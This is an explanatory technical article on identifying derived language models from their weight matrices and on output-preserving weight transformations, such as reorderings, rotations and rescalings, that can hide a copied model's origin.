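# Fingerprinting neural networks from their weight matrices, and how the fingerprints withstand changes that leave outputs the same

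## What a weight fingerprint is and what it compares

A neural network is a function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A language model offered for download consists mostly of a file of several billion weights and a short description of how to arrange them. Anyone who has the file can train the model a little further, cut parts out of it or average it with another model, and publish the result under a new name. A weight fingerprint is a quantity that nobody planted in the weights but that an investigator can compute from them to tell whether two such files are related, and in particular whether one descends from the other.

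Methods of this kind turn each model's weights into something easier to compare, such as a vector or a list of numbers per layer, and measure how similar the two results are. Interpreting that similarity requires knowing how similar unrelated models are. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a layer-by-layer statistic of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and the same statistic of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, which describes a fingerprinting tool of that name, write that people argued over the figure for days before anyone compared it with the correlations for unrelated pairs, which are roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

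### Independent and derived models

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, define relatedness by whether two models' finished weights are statistically independent. A learning algorithm A turns random starting weights θ⁰ into finished weights θ = A(θ⁰). The algorithm includes everything else that goes into training, such as the data, their order, the design decisions and even the randomness used during training, so only θ⁰ counts as random. Separately drawn starting weights are therefore enough to guarantee that two models are independent. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, so the new model has weights θ₂ = A(θ₁) and is not independent of its parent. A derived model is one whose weights come from another model's through fine-tuning, pruning (removing parts), merging (combining the weights of several models) or a similar step.

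Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, and the two models count as independent. Zhu and colleagues treat the teacher's outputs as training data, which belong to A, even though those outputs depend on the teacher's weights. The student's weights start from their own random draw, so there is no reason to expect any row of its matrices to resemble a row of the teacher's. Bin Adil and Aamir accordingly state that no method that works on weights can detect distillation.

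A model labeled "distilled" may still be a derived model, because a developer can start the student from layers copied from the teacher. Zhu and colleagues list DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, as not independent of GPT-2. Their test gave the pair a score of about 10⁻⁶³, whereas scores for independent models are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Cisco, the network equipment company, uses a different definition in its "Model Provenance Constitution", published in April 2026. It counts distillation as descent, along with further training, mechanical changes such as quantization (storing the weights with less precision), exact copying, and any chain of these. Cisco also treats two training runs that begin from the same random seed as unrelated, because no trained weights passed between them, whereas under Zhu and colleagues' definition they are not independent, because they share θ⁰. A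 comparison of weights can detect only what was inherited through the weights, including their starting values, so the statistical definition suits it better.

Two models can be dependent without either descending from the other, as when both are fine-tuned from a common ancestor. Zhu and colleagues name this as a limit of their tests. An investigator usually has to use release dates and documentation to learn which of two related models came first.

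### Fingerprints, planted marks and outputs

A developer who worries about copying can plant a mark in a model before releasing it. Uchida and colleagues did this first, in 2017, by adding a term to the training objective that wrote a binary signature into the weights of an image network. A developer can also plant a secret trigger by training the model to give a fixed odd answer to a fixed odd prompt, and later try that prompt on a suspect model. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, call all planted marks "invasive" fingerprints, and call fingerprints read from an unmodified model "intrinsic". In a narrower usage, only the intrinsic kind is a fingerprint, and a planted mark is a watermark. The distinction matters in practice because a watermark protects a model only if the owner added it before release, while an investigator can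 fingerprint any model whose weights are available.

Watermarks in generated text serve yet another purpose, which is to trace the text. If the code that samples words adds the watermark, anyone who runs the same weights with different code gets text without it.

Investigators can also identify a model from its outputs, such as its answers to chosen questions, its style, or the probabilities it assigns to the next word. This requires only the ability to send queries, which is often all an outsider has. If a company runs a copied model behind a paid interface, for example, outsiders can't see the weights and so can't compute a fingerprint from them. But identifying a model from its outputs is less reliable. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which proposes an output-based method, acknowledges a significant gap in favour of methods with access to the parameters, because outputs vary from one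 run to the next and parameters do not.

What each approach demands of the investigator differs a good deal:

| Approach | Access needed | Must the owner prepare? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight fingerprint | The weights of both models | No |
| Watermark in the weights | The suspect's weights and the owner's key | Yes |
| Secret trigger | Queries to the suspect | Yes |
| Comparison of activations | The ability to run both models and record their internal values | No |
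| Identification from outputs | Queries, sometimes with output probabilities | No |

Weights can be compared quickly without reading all of them. Bin Adil and Aamir sample 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that takes up about 15 gigabytes, and the comparison takes about two minutes without a graphics processor. But full access to the weights doesn't guarantee that a method can identify a model's source. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested methods that use weights or other internal values and were built for text models. When applied to models that also take images, these methods were substantially limited in their ability to identify a source.

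### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are decoder transformers with similar architectures. Cisco notes in the announcement of its own comparison tool that models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks. OpenLLaMA has the architecture of Meta's Llama models but was trained separately. A configuration file therefore cannot show whether a developer copied the weights or trained them from scratch, so the evidence has to come from the numbers in the weight matrices.

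A decoder transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. The embedding matrix E has one row per token in the vocabulary. For each token in the sequence, the model looks up the corresponding row, a vector r of d numbers, and uses it as the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream then passes through a stack of blocks, each of which computes an update from the stream and adds it back.

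Before reading, the model normalises. In the common version, RMSNorm, it divides r by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the norm gain. With g for the vector of gains and * for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, the layer receives

x = g * r / rms(r).

The first half of a block is attention, which moves information between positions using several heads in parallel. In each head, the matrix Q turns x into a query, K turns it into a key, and V turns it into a value. The score between position i and an earlier position j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divided by the square root of their dimension. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. The head uses these shares to take a weighted average of the values, and the matrix O maps the average back into the residual stream.

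Word order enters through rotary position encoding. Before taking the dot product, the model groups the coordinates of queries and keys in pairs and turns each pair through an angle proportional to the position. If T(i) stands for the turn at position i, the score becomes

(T(i)Qxᵢ) · (T(j)Kxⱼ) = (Qxᵢ) · (T(j − i)Kxⱼ),

before the division, and so depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on where in the text they stand. The turns sit between Q and K, which restricts what anyone can do to those two matrices without disturbing the model.

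In the second half of the block, after another normalisation with its own gains, comes the gated MLP, a feed-forward layer that treats each position separately. It computes

D(s(Gx) * Ux),

where G is the gate matrix, U the up matrix, D the down matrix and s a fixed activation function that acts on one number at a time. The intermediate vector has h coordinates, the hidden units. Hidden unit number 5 consists of row 5 of G, row 5 of U and column 5 of D, and of nothing else. After the last block the model normalises once more and multiplies by the output matrix W, which gives one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

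| Symbol | Part | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| E | Embedding | vocabulary × d |
| g | Norm gains, one set per normalisation | d |
| Q, K, V | Query, key and value matrices | total head width × d |
| O | Attention output matrix | d × total head width |
| G, U | Gate and up matrices | h × d |
| D | Down matrix | d × h |
| W | Output matrix | vocabulary × d |

In many models K and V have fewer rows than Q, because groups of heads share them. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks, with d = 4,096 and h = 14,336, so each block's gate matrix holds almost 59 million numbers.

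### Measures of similarity and of error

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for (1, 2) and (2, 4), which point the same way, and 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). For long, unrelated vectors it is nearly always close to 0, so it distinguishes related models from unrelated ones well when the weights are still in their original places. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a similarity of 0.998 between a 4-bit copy of the model Mistral-7B and the original, and 0.003 between the copy and an unrelated model of the same shape.

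That test depends on position, but someone can rewrite a model's weights in ways that change positions without altering its outputs. Two kinds of matrix describe much of this rewriting. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying by it reorders coordinates, for instance (3, 7, 9) into (9, 3, 7). An orthogonal matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix, and multiplying by it preserves lengths and angles. For example, a quarter turn sends (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and both have length 5. Every permutation matrix is orthogonal, but some orthogonal matrices are not permutations and can mix all the coordinates together, so that none of the original numbers remains.

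Some quantities stay the same under such changes. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. For example, the matrix that sends (a, b) to (3b, 2a) has singular values 3 and 2. Multiplying a matrix by an orthogonal matrix, on the left or the right, does not change its singular values.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two matrices X and Y whose rows correspond, for example because row 12 in both belongs to the same token. After subtracting the mean from every column, the usual linear version is

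CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Take the corners of a triangle as the rows of X, then turn the triangle and double its size to get Y: CKA is 1, because neither rotation nor uniform scaling of the columns affects it. Shuffling the corners of Y alone can lower the value, so CKA needs to know which row goes with which.

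Unlike these numbers, a p-value measures how surprising a result is. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the two models are independent. Zhu and colleagues obtain one by randomly reordering the units of Llama 2 7B 99 times, in ways that leave its outputs unchanged, and measuring the distance from each version, including the original, to a second model. If the second model is independent and training treats all units alike, the original is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 distances. With Vicuna 1.5, a fine-tune of Llama 2, the original was closer than all 99 reordered copies, giving a p-value of 1/100. With the first-generation Llama 7B, which Meta trained separately, the p-value was 0.98.

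A false positive is a finding that two independent models are related. Anyone who calls a pair related whenever the p-value is 0.01 or less will be wrong about one independent pair in a hundred. The chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of comparisons. Bin Adil and Aamir check each suspect against 37 base models. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent per comparison, an unrelated model would have about a 31 per cent chance of matching at least one of them, if the comparisons were independent. Their own threshold produced no false positives on 107 unrelated pairs. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to almost 3 per cent, even if one treats the pairs as separate trials, which is generous because the same models recur in them.

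### Who needs the answer

Licence holders have the most direct interest in fingerprinting. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. According to Xu and colleagues, its developer, the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Zhu and colleagues compared Miqu's weights with those of Meta's Llama 2 70B and got a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number their arithmetic could represent. Two other models of the same size, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.571 and 0.539 against Llama 2. Also in 2024, the team behind Llama3-V released a model derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without crediting it, and withdrew their model after outsiders noticed.

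The difficulty for auditors is the number of models. Hugging Face held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. *Two Loops*, Luong's 2026 paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that Alibaba's Qwen family alone had over 100,000 derivatives there by March 2026. Uploaders can name a model's parent, but the field is optional and unchecked. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a count by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60 per cent of models had no documented parent.

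Buyers also want to know what they are installing. A flaw or backdoor in a base model may persist in models derived from it, and its licence terms may still apply to them. Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit for these buyers, as an open-source tool that compares weights. The tool misjudged four of 111 test pairs, all involving drastic changes such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers and half the width. Cisco counts that distillation as a missed relation, but Zhu and colleagues would call the tool's answer correct if the smaller model started from fresh weights.

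In August 2026 Cisco and VAIL, a company that fingerprints models by their behaviour, applied their methods to NVIDIA's Nemotron family, whose origins are partly known. NVIDIA says it built some of these models on Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama weights and some on its own. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked up each Nemotron model's nearest neighbours in a catalogue and counted the Qwen models among them. Cisco ranked 184 models by the similarity of their weights and took the nearest 15. VAIL ranked 1,159 models by a fingerprint computed from the scores each model gives to possible next tokens on fixed inputs, and took the nearest 100.

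| Documented base weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods recovered the documented order, and randomly reshuffling the models among the three groups almost never produced an order as clear (p = 0.00001 for weights, 0.00002 for behaviour). Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, showed no excess of Qwen neighbours. In the middle row, models built on NVIDIA's own weights are at the catalogue average for Qwen neighbours when Cisco compares weights and above it when VAIL compares behaviour. NVIDIA also documents using Qwen models to generate training data, which could produce this pattern,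 though Chang and colleagues say they cannot rule out chance or differences between the catalogues.

This is good evidence about groups of models, but it is not enough to establish what a single model was built from. In Cisco's ranking, the Qwen share ran from 7 to 33 per cent both among the Qwen-based models and among those built on NVIDIA's own weights, so no cut-off on that share could separate the two groups. Part of the reason may be that "Qwen" is a brand covering many separate training runs. A model built on a small Qwen checkpoint does not descend from a large one, and under Cisco's constitution, models of different sizes in one family are not related just because they share a name. Weight fingerprints are much better at the narrower task of checking a suspect model against one named parent.

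Chang and colleagues treat a fingerprint as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of descent. Cisco's constitution is similarly cautious. It classifies doubtful pairs as unrelated, on the grounds that a false positive leads straight to an accusation or an incident report, while other checks will catch a missed relationship. That reasoning suits a licence dispute better than it suits a buyer looking for an inherited backdoor, for whom a missed relationship may do more harm. Cisco advises buyers to ask vendors first for the base checkpoint, the method of derivation and any teacher models, and to use fingerprints where the records are incomplete or inconsistent. Weights cannot show who hosts a model, who receives its users' data or who can update it.

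## Weight changes that leave a transformer's outputs unchanged

Many different sets of weights give a model the same output for every input, up to rounding. Anyone who has one set can produce another with a few matrix multiplications, without data or training. Such a change is an output-preserving transformation. Engineers use these transformations to make models easier to compress, and someone who copies a model can use them to make the copied weights look unrelated to the original.

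Nearly all of these rewritings rest on one piece of algebra. If a model multiplies a vector x by a matrix A and the result by a matrix B, then for any invertible matrix M

BAx = (BM⁻¹)(MA)x,

so MA and BM⁻¹ can take the places of A and B. In a transformer something usually happens between the two multiplications, such as an activation function, a softmax, a normalisation or a rotary turn, and M has to pass through that step and come out intact on the other side. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) sorts the parts of a network by what they let through. Purely linear computation passes any invertible matrix, RMSNorm passes rotations, and an activation function that acts on one number at a time passes little more than a change of order.

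Zhu and colleagues list six transformations, T1 to T6, for Llama-type models. Their Theorem 5 states that applying T3 to T6 together leaves the outputs unchanged. T2, T4 and T6 act inside a single block, T1 and T3 change the residual stream and so affect the entire network, and T5 changes the norm gains.

### Reordering and rescaling the hidden units

The output of the gated MLP, D(s(Gx) * Ux), is the sum of its hidden units' contributions, so their order makes no difference. For a permutation matrix P of size h × h, T2 replaces

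G by PG, U by PU, and D by DPᵀ.

Because s acts on each coordinate separately, s(PGx) equals Ps(Gx). Reordering two vectors by P and then multiplying them coordinatewise gives the same result as multiplying them first and then reordering the product. The factor Pᵀ in the new D then restores the original order.

Reordering the hidden units of an MLP can change its weight matrices without changing its output. For example, a gated MLP with two inputs, two hidden units and one output computes D(ReLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Suppose G is the identity matrix, U has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and D is (1, 1). For x = (1, 2), ReLU(Gx) is (1, 2) and Ux is (2, 6). Their product is (2, 12), and D adds its entries to give 14. Swapping the two hidden units gives G the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and U the rows (0, 3) and (2, 0), while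 D stays the same because its entries are equal. ReLU(Gx) is then (2, 1), Ux is (6, 2), their product is (12, 2), and the output is still 14. The cosine similarity between the old and new U, computed over all four entries, is 0.

The number of ways to order the hidden units in one block of Llama 3.1 8B has more than 53,000 digits, and each block can be ordered independently.

T6 multiplies U by a nonzero number c and divides D by c. No function is applied to Ux before the product, so c cancels when the product is multiplied by D. Zhu and colleagues use one constant per block, but Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, points out that each unit can have its own constant, which can be negative. In the example, multiplying the first row of U by −10 and the first entry of D by −1/10 leaves that unit's contribution at 2. *Same Function, Different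 Gradients* (2026) gives the same unit-by-unit rule for Llama-style models.

The gate matrix can't generally be rescaled this way, because its output goes into s, and s(cz) does not equal c times s(z) for the usual activation functions, SiLU and GELU. ReLU is an exception when c is positive. Older models such as GPT-2 have a plain MLP, D s(Ux), in which U feeds the activation function, so with GELU, rescaling and sign flips change the output and only the reordering preserves it.

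Rotating the hidden units would also change the outputs, because the product multiplies each value from the gate by the value at the same position from U, and a rotation would mix values across positions. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method that looks for coordinates in which rounding a model's weights to a few bits does little damage, runs into this obstacle. D can absorb the inverse rotation, but the matrices before the product cannot fully absorb the rotation itself.

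### Values and outputs

Attention leaves more room. If aᵢⱼ is the share that position i gives to position j, a head adds

O Σⱼ aᵢⱼVxⱼ

to the residual stream at position i. The shares are single numbers, so any invertible matrix M passes through the sum. Replacing V by MV and O by OM⁻¹ changes both matrices and nothing else. M need not be a rotation: it can stretch, shear and mix the head's coordinates at will. Rotary encoding has no bearing on it, because the turns act only on queries and keys.

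This transformation is missing from Zhu and colleagues' list, though other work treats it as standard. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) includes it, along with the simpler change of reordering whole heads. Reordering heads works for the same reason as reordering hidden units, because the model adds their contributions together. *GaugeQuant* notes that when several query heads share one value matrix, as in Llama 3.1 8B, they must also share M. The same M⁻¹ then applies to every slice of O that belongs to the group.

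### Queries and keys under rotary encoding

In a model that adds position vectors to the embeddings, the attention score between positions i and j is xᵢᵀQᵀKxⱼ, up to division by a constant. Replacing Q with MQ and K with (M⁻¹)ᵀK, for any invertible M, leaves QᵀK unchanged. If M is a rotation R (T4), then (R⁻¹)ᵀ = R, so Q and K are both multiplied by R.

Rotary encoding puts a turn between the two matrices. The score becomes

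xᵢᵀQᵀT(j − i)Kxⱼ,

and after T4 the middle reads QᵀRᵀT(j − i)RK. The rotation cancels only if RᵀT(n)R = T(n) for every distance n, which means that R has to commute with all the turns. Most rotations do not. T turns each pair of coordinates at its own speed, and exchanging two pairs, for instance, would make the numbers of one pair turn at the speed of the other.

In a rotary model, each pair can still be changed separately. Rotating a pair by the same angle in Q and K leaves the outputs unchanged, as does multiplying it by a factor in Q and dividing it by the same factor in K. A head of width 128 has 64 pairs, so 64 angles and 64 factors can be chosen freely. That is 128 numbers, compared with 128 × 128 = 16,384 for an unrestricted M. *GaugeQuant* does not use the angles, on the grounds that they are too few to help with compression.

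*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two single attention layers with rotary encoding compute the same function, their weights differ only by a reordering of heads, an invertible map between V and O in each head, and pairwise rotations and scalings between Q and K. The theorem requires that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads in a layer compute the same scores, which holds for almost all weights. The main step of the proof shows that heads with different scores are linearly independent, meaning that their sum is zero for every input only if each head's product OV is zero. Applying this to the difference between two equivalent layers shows that every head in one has a matching head in the other.

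Zhu and colleagues' proof of Theorem 5 leaves out rotary encoding and the division into heads, and it allows R to be any d × d rotation, even one that mixes the coordinates of different heads. Llama models have both rotary encoding and separate heads, so for them T4 is valid only within the smaller family. The omission does not seem to have affected the experiments. Zhu and colleagues' measure of the divergence between the outputs of Llama 2 7B and its fine-tune Vicuna 1.5 was −10.874 both before and after they rewrote Vicuna's weights. A rotation incompatible with the rotary turns would have changed that figure.

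Two models with the same outputs can behave differently in further training. Multiplying Q by c and dividing K by c shrinks the gradient for Q by a factor of c and increases the gradient for K by the same factor (*Same Function, Different Gradients*). A rewritten copy may therefore diverge from the original when both are fine-tuned, even on the same data.

### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream connects all the blocks, so a change to it has to be the same everywhere. The embedding E and each block's O and D matrices write to the stream. Each block's Q, K, V, G and U matrices, and the output matrix W, read from it after a normalisation.

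Suppose all norm gains are 1. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) shows that one can then rotate the stream by any orthogonal matrix R without changing the outputs. The writing matrices must produce Rr instead of r, so every row of E is rotated by R, O becomes RO and D becomes RD. A rotation preserves length, so rms(Rr) = rms(r), and the normalised vector is the old one rotated by R. The reading matrices undo the rotation, with Q becoming QRᵀ and likewise for the rest. *SliceGPT* uses this freedom to line the stream up with its most important directions, and then deletes the least important ones with little loss in performance.

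The learned gains complicate this. Multiplying by the gains g means applying the diagonal matrix diag(g), which acts along the original axes, and after a rotation those axes point elsewhere. Take two coordinates with gains 2 and 1 and turn the stream by 45 degrees. To reproduce the original computation in the turned coordinates, the model would have to apply

R diag(2, 1) Rᵀ, a matrix with 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it.

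A list of gains can hold only the diagonal entries of a matrix. This isn't a problem if R only reorders the coordinates (T1), because we can reorder the gains to match. Sign flips aren't a problem either, because flipping a coordinate's sign before multiplying by its gain gives the same result as flipping it afterward.

For all other rotations the remedy lies in the matrices that follow the normalisation. The model multiplies by the gains and then immediately by Q, K or V, so one can move the gains into those matrices and set them to 1. One can equally set them to any other non-zero numbers g′ and divide by these in the next matrix, which is T5. Together with the rotation, T3, this gives

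Q′ = Q diag(g) Rᵀ diag(1/g′),

and the same right-hand factor for every other matrix that reads from the same normalisation.

Theorem 5 can be proved by following the stream through the network. Let r be the original stream. The new embedding makes the rewritten stream start as Rr, and the normalisation turns this into diag(g′)Rr / rms(r). Multiplying by Q′ cancels g′ and then R, leaving the original query, Q diag(g)r / rms(r). Keys, values and the inputs to the hidden units are unchanged for the same reason. Each block therefore computes its original update, which the new O and D rotate by R before adding it to the stream. The rewritten stream is still R times the original one, so the same argument applies to the next block. After the last block, the new W undoes the rotation. Zhu and colleagues write the normalisation's divisor as a variance, but the argument needs the mean square that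 RMSNorm uses, because a rotation can change the mean and therefore the variance.

| | Change | What a Llama-type model requires |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Reorder the coordinates of the residual stream | The gains move with them |
| T2 | Reorder the hidden units of an MLP | The same order in G, U and D |
| T3 | Rotate the residual stream | The reading matrices absorb the gains |
| T4 | Rotate Q and K together | The rotation stays within each head and commutes with the rotary turns |
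| T5 | Replace the norm gains | The new gains are not zero, and the reading matrices compensate |
| T6 | Multiply U by c, divide D by c | c is not zero |

A copier who keeps the standard architecture must use the same rotation R at every block. To use a different rotation at each block, Ashkboos and colleagues had to insert a d × d matrix into the residual connection around the block. The model must apply this matrix every time it runs, and anyone who reads the code can see it.

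A rotation can also be detected in models with tied embeddings, which store E and W as a single matrix. Reorderings and sign flips change E and W in the same way, so they stay equal. After a general rotation, however, the final gains have to be folded into W but not E, so the two matrices differ and the file must store both.

### LayerNorm

GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing. Flipping the sign of one coordinate changes that mean, so it matters whether the flip comes before or after the subtraction. For example, subtracting the mean turns (1, 3) into (−1, 1), and flipping the second sign then gives (−1, −1). Flipping the second sign first gives (1, −3), which becomes (2, −2) after the subtraction. Sweeney proves that LayerNorm models which keep their gains in place allow reorderings and one sign flip of all coordinates together,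 whereas RMSNorm models allow a separate flip for each coordinate. When Sweeney flipped signs independently in GPT-2 as a control, the logits (the scores before the final softmax) changed by as much as 105.8.

LayerNorm's mean subtraction also restricts which rotations leave the outputs unchanged. It removes the part of the vector that lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this special direction as the reason LayerNorm does not commute with arbitrary rotations. A rotation that leaves this direction in place does commute with the subtraction, so once the next matrices have absorbed the gains, a copier can still freely rotate the other d − 1 dimensions.

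Ashkboos and colleagues remove the restriction by replacing the LayerNorm between blocks with RMSNorm. They build the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream and move the gains into the matrices that read from it. Any rotation can then be used. The conversion preserves the outputs, but the model's code and configuration must specify RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm.

### Whether RMSNorm rules out rotations

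Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, reach a much narrower conclusion about the residual stream and build a fingerprint on it. In Theorem 4.3, they state that a change to the embeddings of the form cPS, where c is a number, P a permutation and S a diagonal matrix of signs, passes through RMSNorm if the gains are adjusted and the small constant that prevents division by zero is multiplied by c². In Theorem 4.4, they divide the changes to Q and K into those that compensate for cPS and rotations that leave the rotary scores unchanged. They conclude that embeddings, queries and keys admit no other changes, apart from an error term for later training.

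Theorem 4.3 is sound, since its only claim is that these changes leave the outputs unchanged. The claim that other changes do not rests on the appendix to the paper's third version. There Zeng and colleagues look for new gains with which the normalisation, applied to the rotated stream, returns exactly its old output, rotated. This requires R diag(g) Rᵀ to be diagonal, which it usually is not, as in the example with gains 2 and 1.

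But the outputs can stay the same without meeting that requirement. The model only uses the normalised vector by multiplying it with the next matrices, and those can correct whatever the gains cannot express. T3 and T5 together do this. They even fit Zeng and colleagues' definition of a manipulation, which lets an arbitrary matrix multiply Q and K from the right. The restriction comes from the paper's Proposition 4.2, which says that a change passes through a component if it commutes with each step of the component separately. That condition is sufficient, but the appendix treats it as necessary.

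Sweeney proved that the only orthogonal changes to an RMSNorm stream that preserve the outputs are reorderings and sign flips, as long as the gains stay in the normalisation and no two coordinates have the same gains in every normalisation. Sweeney checked the second condition on five public models from the Llama 3.2, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families. Within a single normalisation, up to 345 coordinates shared their gain with another, but no two coordinates matched in every normalisation. Once the neighbouring matrices absorb the gains, any rotation can be applied without changing the outputs. Zeng and colleagues' claim therefore holds for a copier who adjusts only the gains, but not if the copier also rewrites the matrices after them. AWM's alignment step searches only for reorderings and sign flips.

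Theorem 4.4 has a smaller gap of the same kind. It allows pairwise rotations of Q and K, but it doesn't allow stretching Q and reversing the stretch in K. *Same Function, Different Gradients* and Tran and colleagues both show that rotary encoding permits this change too.

Even reorderings and sign flips matter in practice, because they break anything that refers to a coordinate by its number. Sweeney trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make Qwen2.5-1.5B classify the sentiment of sentences, then applied a reordering and sign flips to the underlying model. The adapter had an accuracy of 0.945 on the original model. Applying the same reordering and sign flips to the adapter gave an accuracy of 0.944 on the changed model. Applying only the reordering gave 0.523, no better than the model without an adapter.

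### How much freedom there is in total

The changes combine freely, because they act on different sides of the matrices. Write P for the order of the hidden units, Λ for a diagonal matrix with the units' scaling factors, and M for the map inside a head. A copier can then publish

G′ = PG diag(g) Rᵀ diag(1/g′),
U′ = ΛPU diag(g) Rᵀ diag(1/g′),
D′ = RDPᵀΛ⁻¹,
V′ = MV diag(g) Rᵀ diag(1/g′),
O′ = ROM⁻¹,

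where g and g′ are the old and new gains of whichever normalisation comes before the matrix. The same R appears in every block, while each block has its own P and Λ and each head or group of heads its own M. On the left of G there is only a permutation, so up to their order the gate's rows change only through factors that all rows share. No other matrix in the block keeps its hidden or head coordinates so nearly intact.

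The dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B show how large each of these freedoms is. The model has 65 normalisations and 32 blocks. In each block, 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, each of width 128.

| Change | Numbers one can choose freely |
|---|---|
| Rotation of the residual stream | 8,386,560 |
| Invertible maps between V and O | 4,194,304 |
| Scaling factors of the hidden units | 458,752 |
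| Norm gains | 266,240 |
| Turns and stretches of Q and K | 32,768 |

In total, these changes allow about 13.3 million continuous choices, less than 0.2 per cent of the model's 8 billion weights, plus the discrete choices of order and sign. So the weights contain a great deal of information that these changes cannot erase. But a single rotation of the residual stream alters practically every number in every large matrix.

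### What the list leaves out

Nobody has a complete list of output-preserving transformations for a whole transformer. Zhu and colleagues say that their list may not be exhaustive, and it omits the maps between V and O. Tran and colleagues, whose theorem covers one attention layer, write that they know of no complete characterisation across the layers of a deep model.

*Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes, for each layer, the changes inside attention heads and the reorderings of heads that preserve the outputs, including the smaller set that rotary encoding permits. For the full model, it takes the product of the layers' sets. It counts over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. Twelve blocks of twelve heads, with two free 64 × 64 matrices per head, would give 1,179,648. The description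 omits reordering hidden units and rotating the residual stream, which also preserve the outputs, so "complete" can refer only to attention.

Theorems of this kind also assume that the models have the same shape, but a copier can change the shape. The copier can duplicate a hidden unit, keeping the same rows of G and U, and split its column of D between the two copies. In the earlier example, the second unit contributes 12. Two copies of it with entries of 0.25 and 0.75 in D contribute 3 and 9, so the output is still 14. The "semi-permutations" in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, which mix a few coordinates with weights, come close to splitting units in this way. The copier can also add a unit with arbitrary rows in G and U and a column of zeros in D, or an entire block whose O and D are zero, which adds nothing to the stream. All these additions use more memory and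 computing time, and the configuration file shows the new dimensions, but a fingerprint that requires equal shapes or a one-to-one match of units has to handle them.

### Rounding

In theory these changes preserve the outputs exactly, but on a computer they do so only approximately, because the machine rounds after each operation and the result of a long addition depends slightly on the order of its terms. Sweeney measured the effect of random reorderings, with sign flips where the architecture allows them, in seven models running with 32-bit numbers. The largest difference in any logit was 1.28 × 10⁻⁴, for Llama 2 7B Chat. For Llama 3.1 8B, the largest was 7.44 × 10⁻⁵. When Sweeney applied the change incorrectly to TinyLlama, transforming the matrices that write to the residual stream but not their biases, the logits moved by 10.1.

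Sweeney's small differences apply to changes that move weights around or flip their signs without altering their size. A rotation or an invertible map computes new weights, which the copier has to round again when saving the file. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, this rounding can change a weight by up to 0.4 per cent. Wang and Wang report that permissible changes inside the heads of GPT-2 models, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, preserved the outputs to machine precision. Unlike a rotation, a map that stretches some directions far more than others would preserve the outputs less accurately, because its inverse magnifies the rounding errors in the directions that the map shrinks.

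## Comparing weights position by position

The simplest way to compare two models is to take the same matrix from each and measure how well the numbers agree, entry by entry. Investigators mostly use cosine similarity or the L2 distance, which is the length of the difference between two lists of numbers a and b:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b.

Neither figure means much without a baseline, because both depend on things unrelated to descent. Suppose fine-tuning moves a model's weights, which have length 10, by 6. By the formula, two unrelated models with perpendicular weights of lengths 3 and 4 are 5 apart, so the unrelated pair is closer by raw distance. According to Zhu and colleagues, Jiashu Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that some related models were further apart than unrelated ones, and concluded that distance was an unreliable sign of descent.

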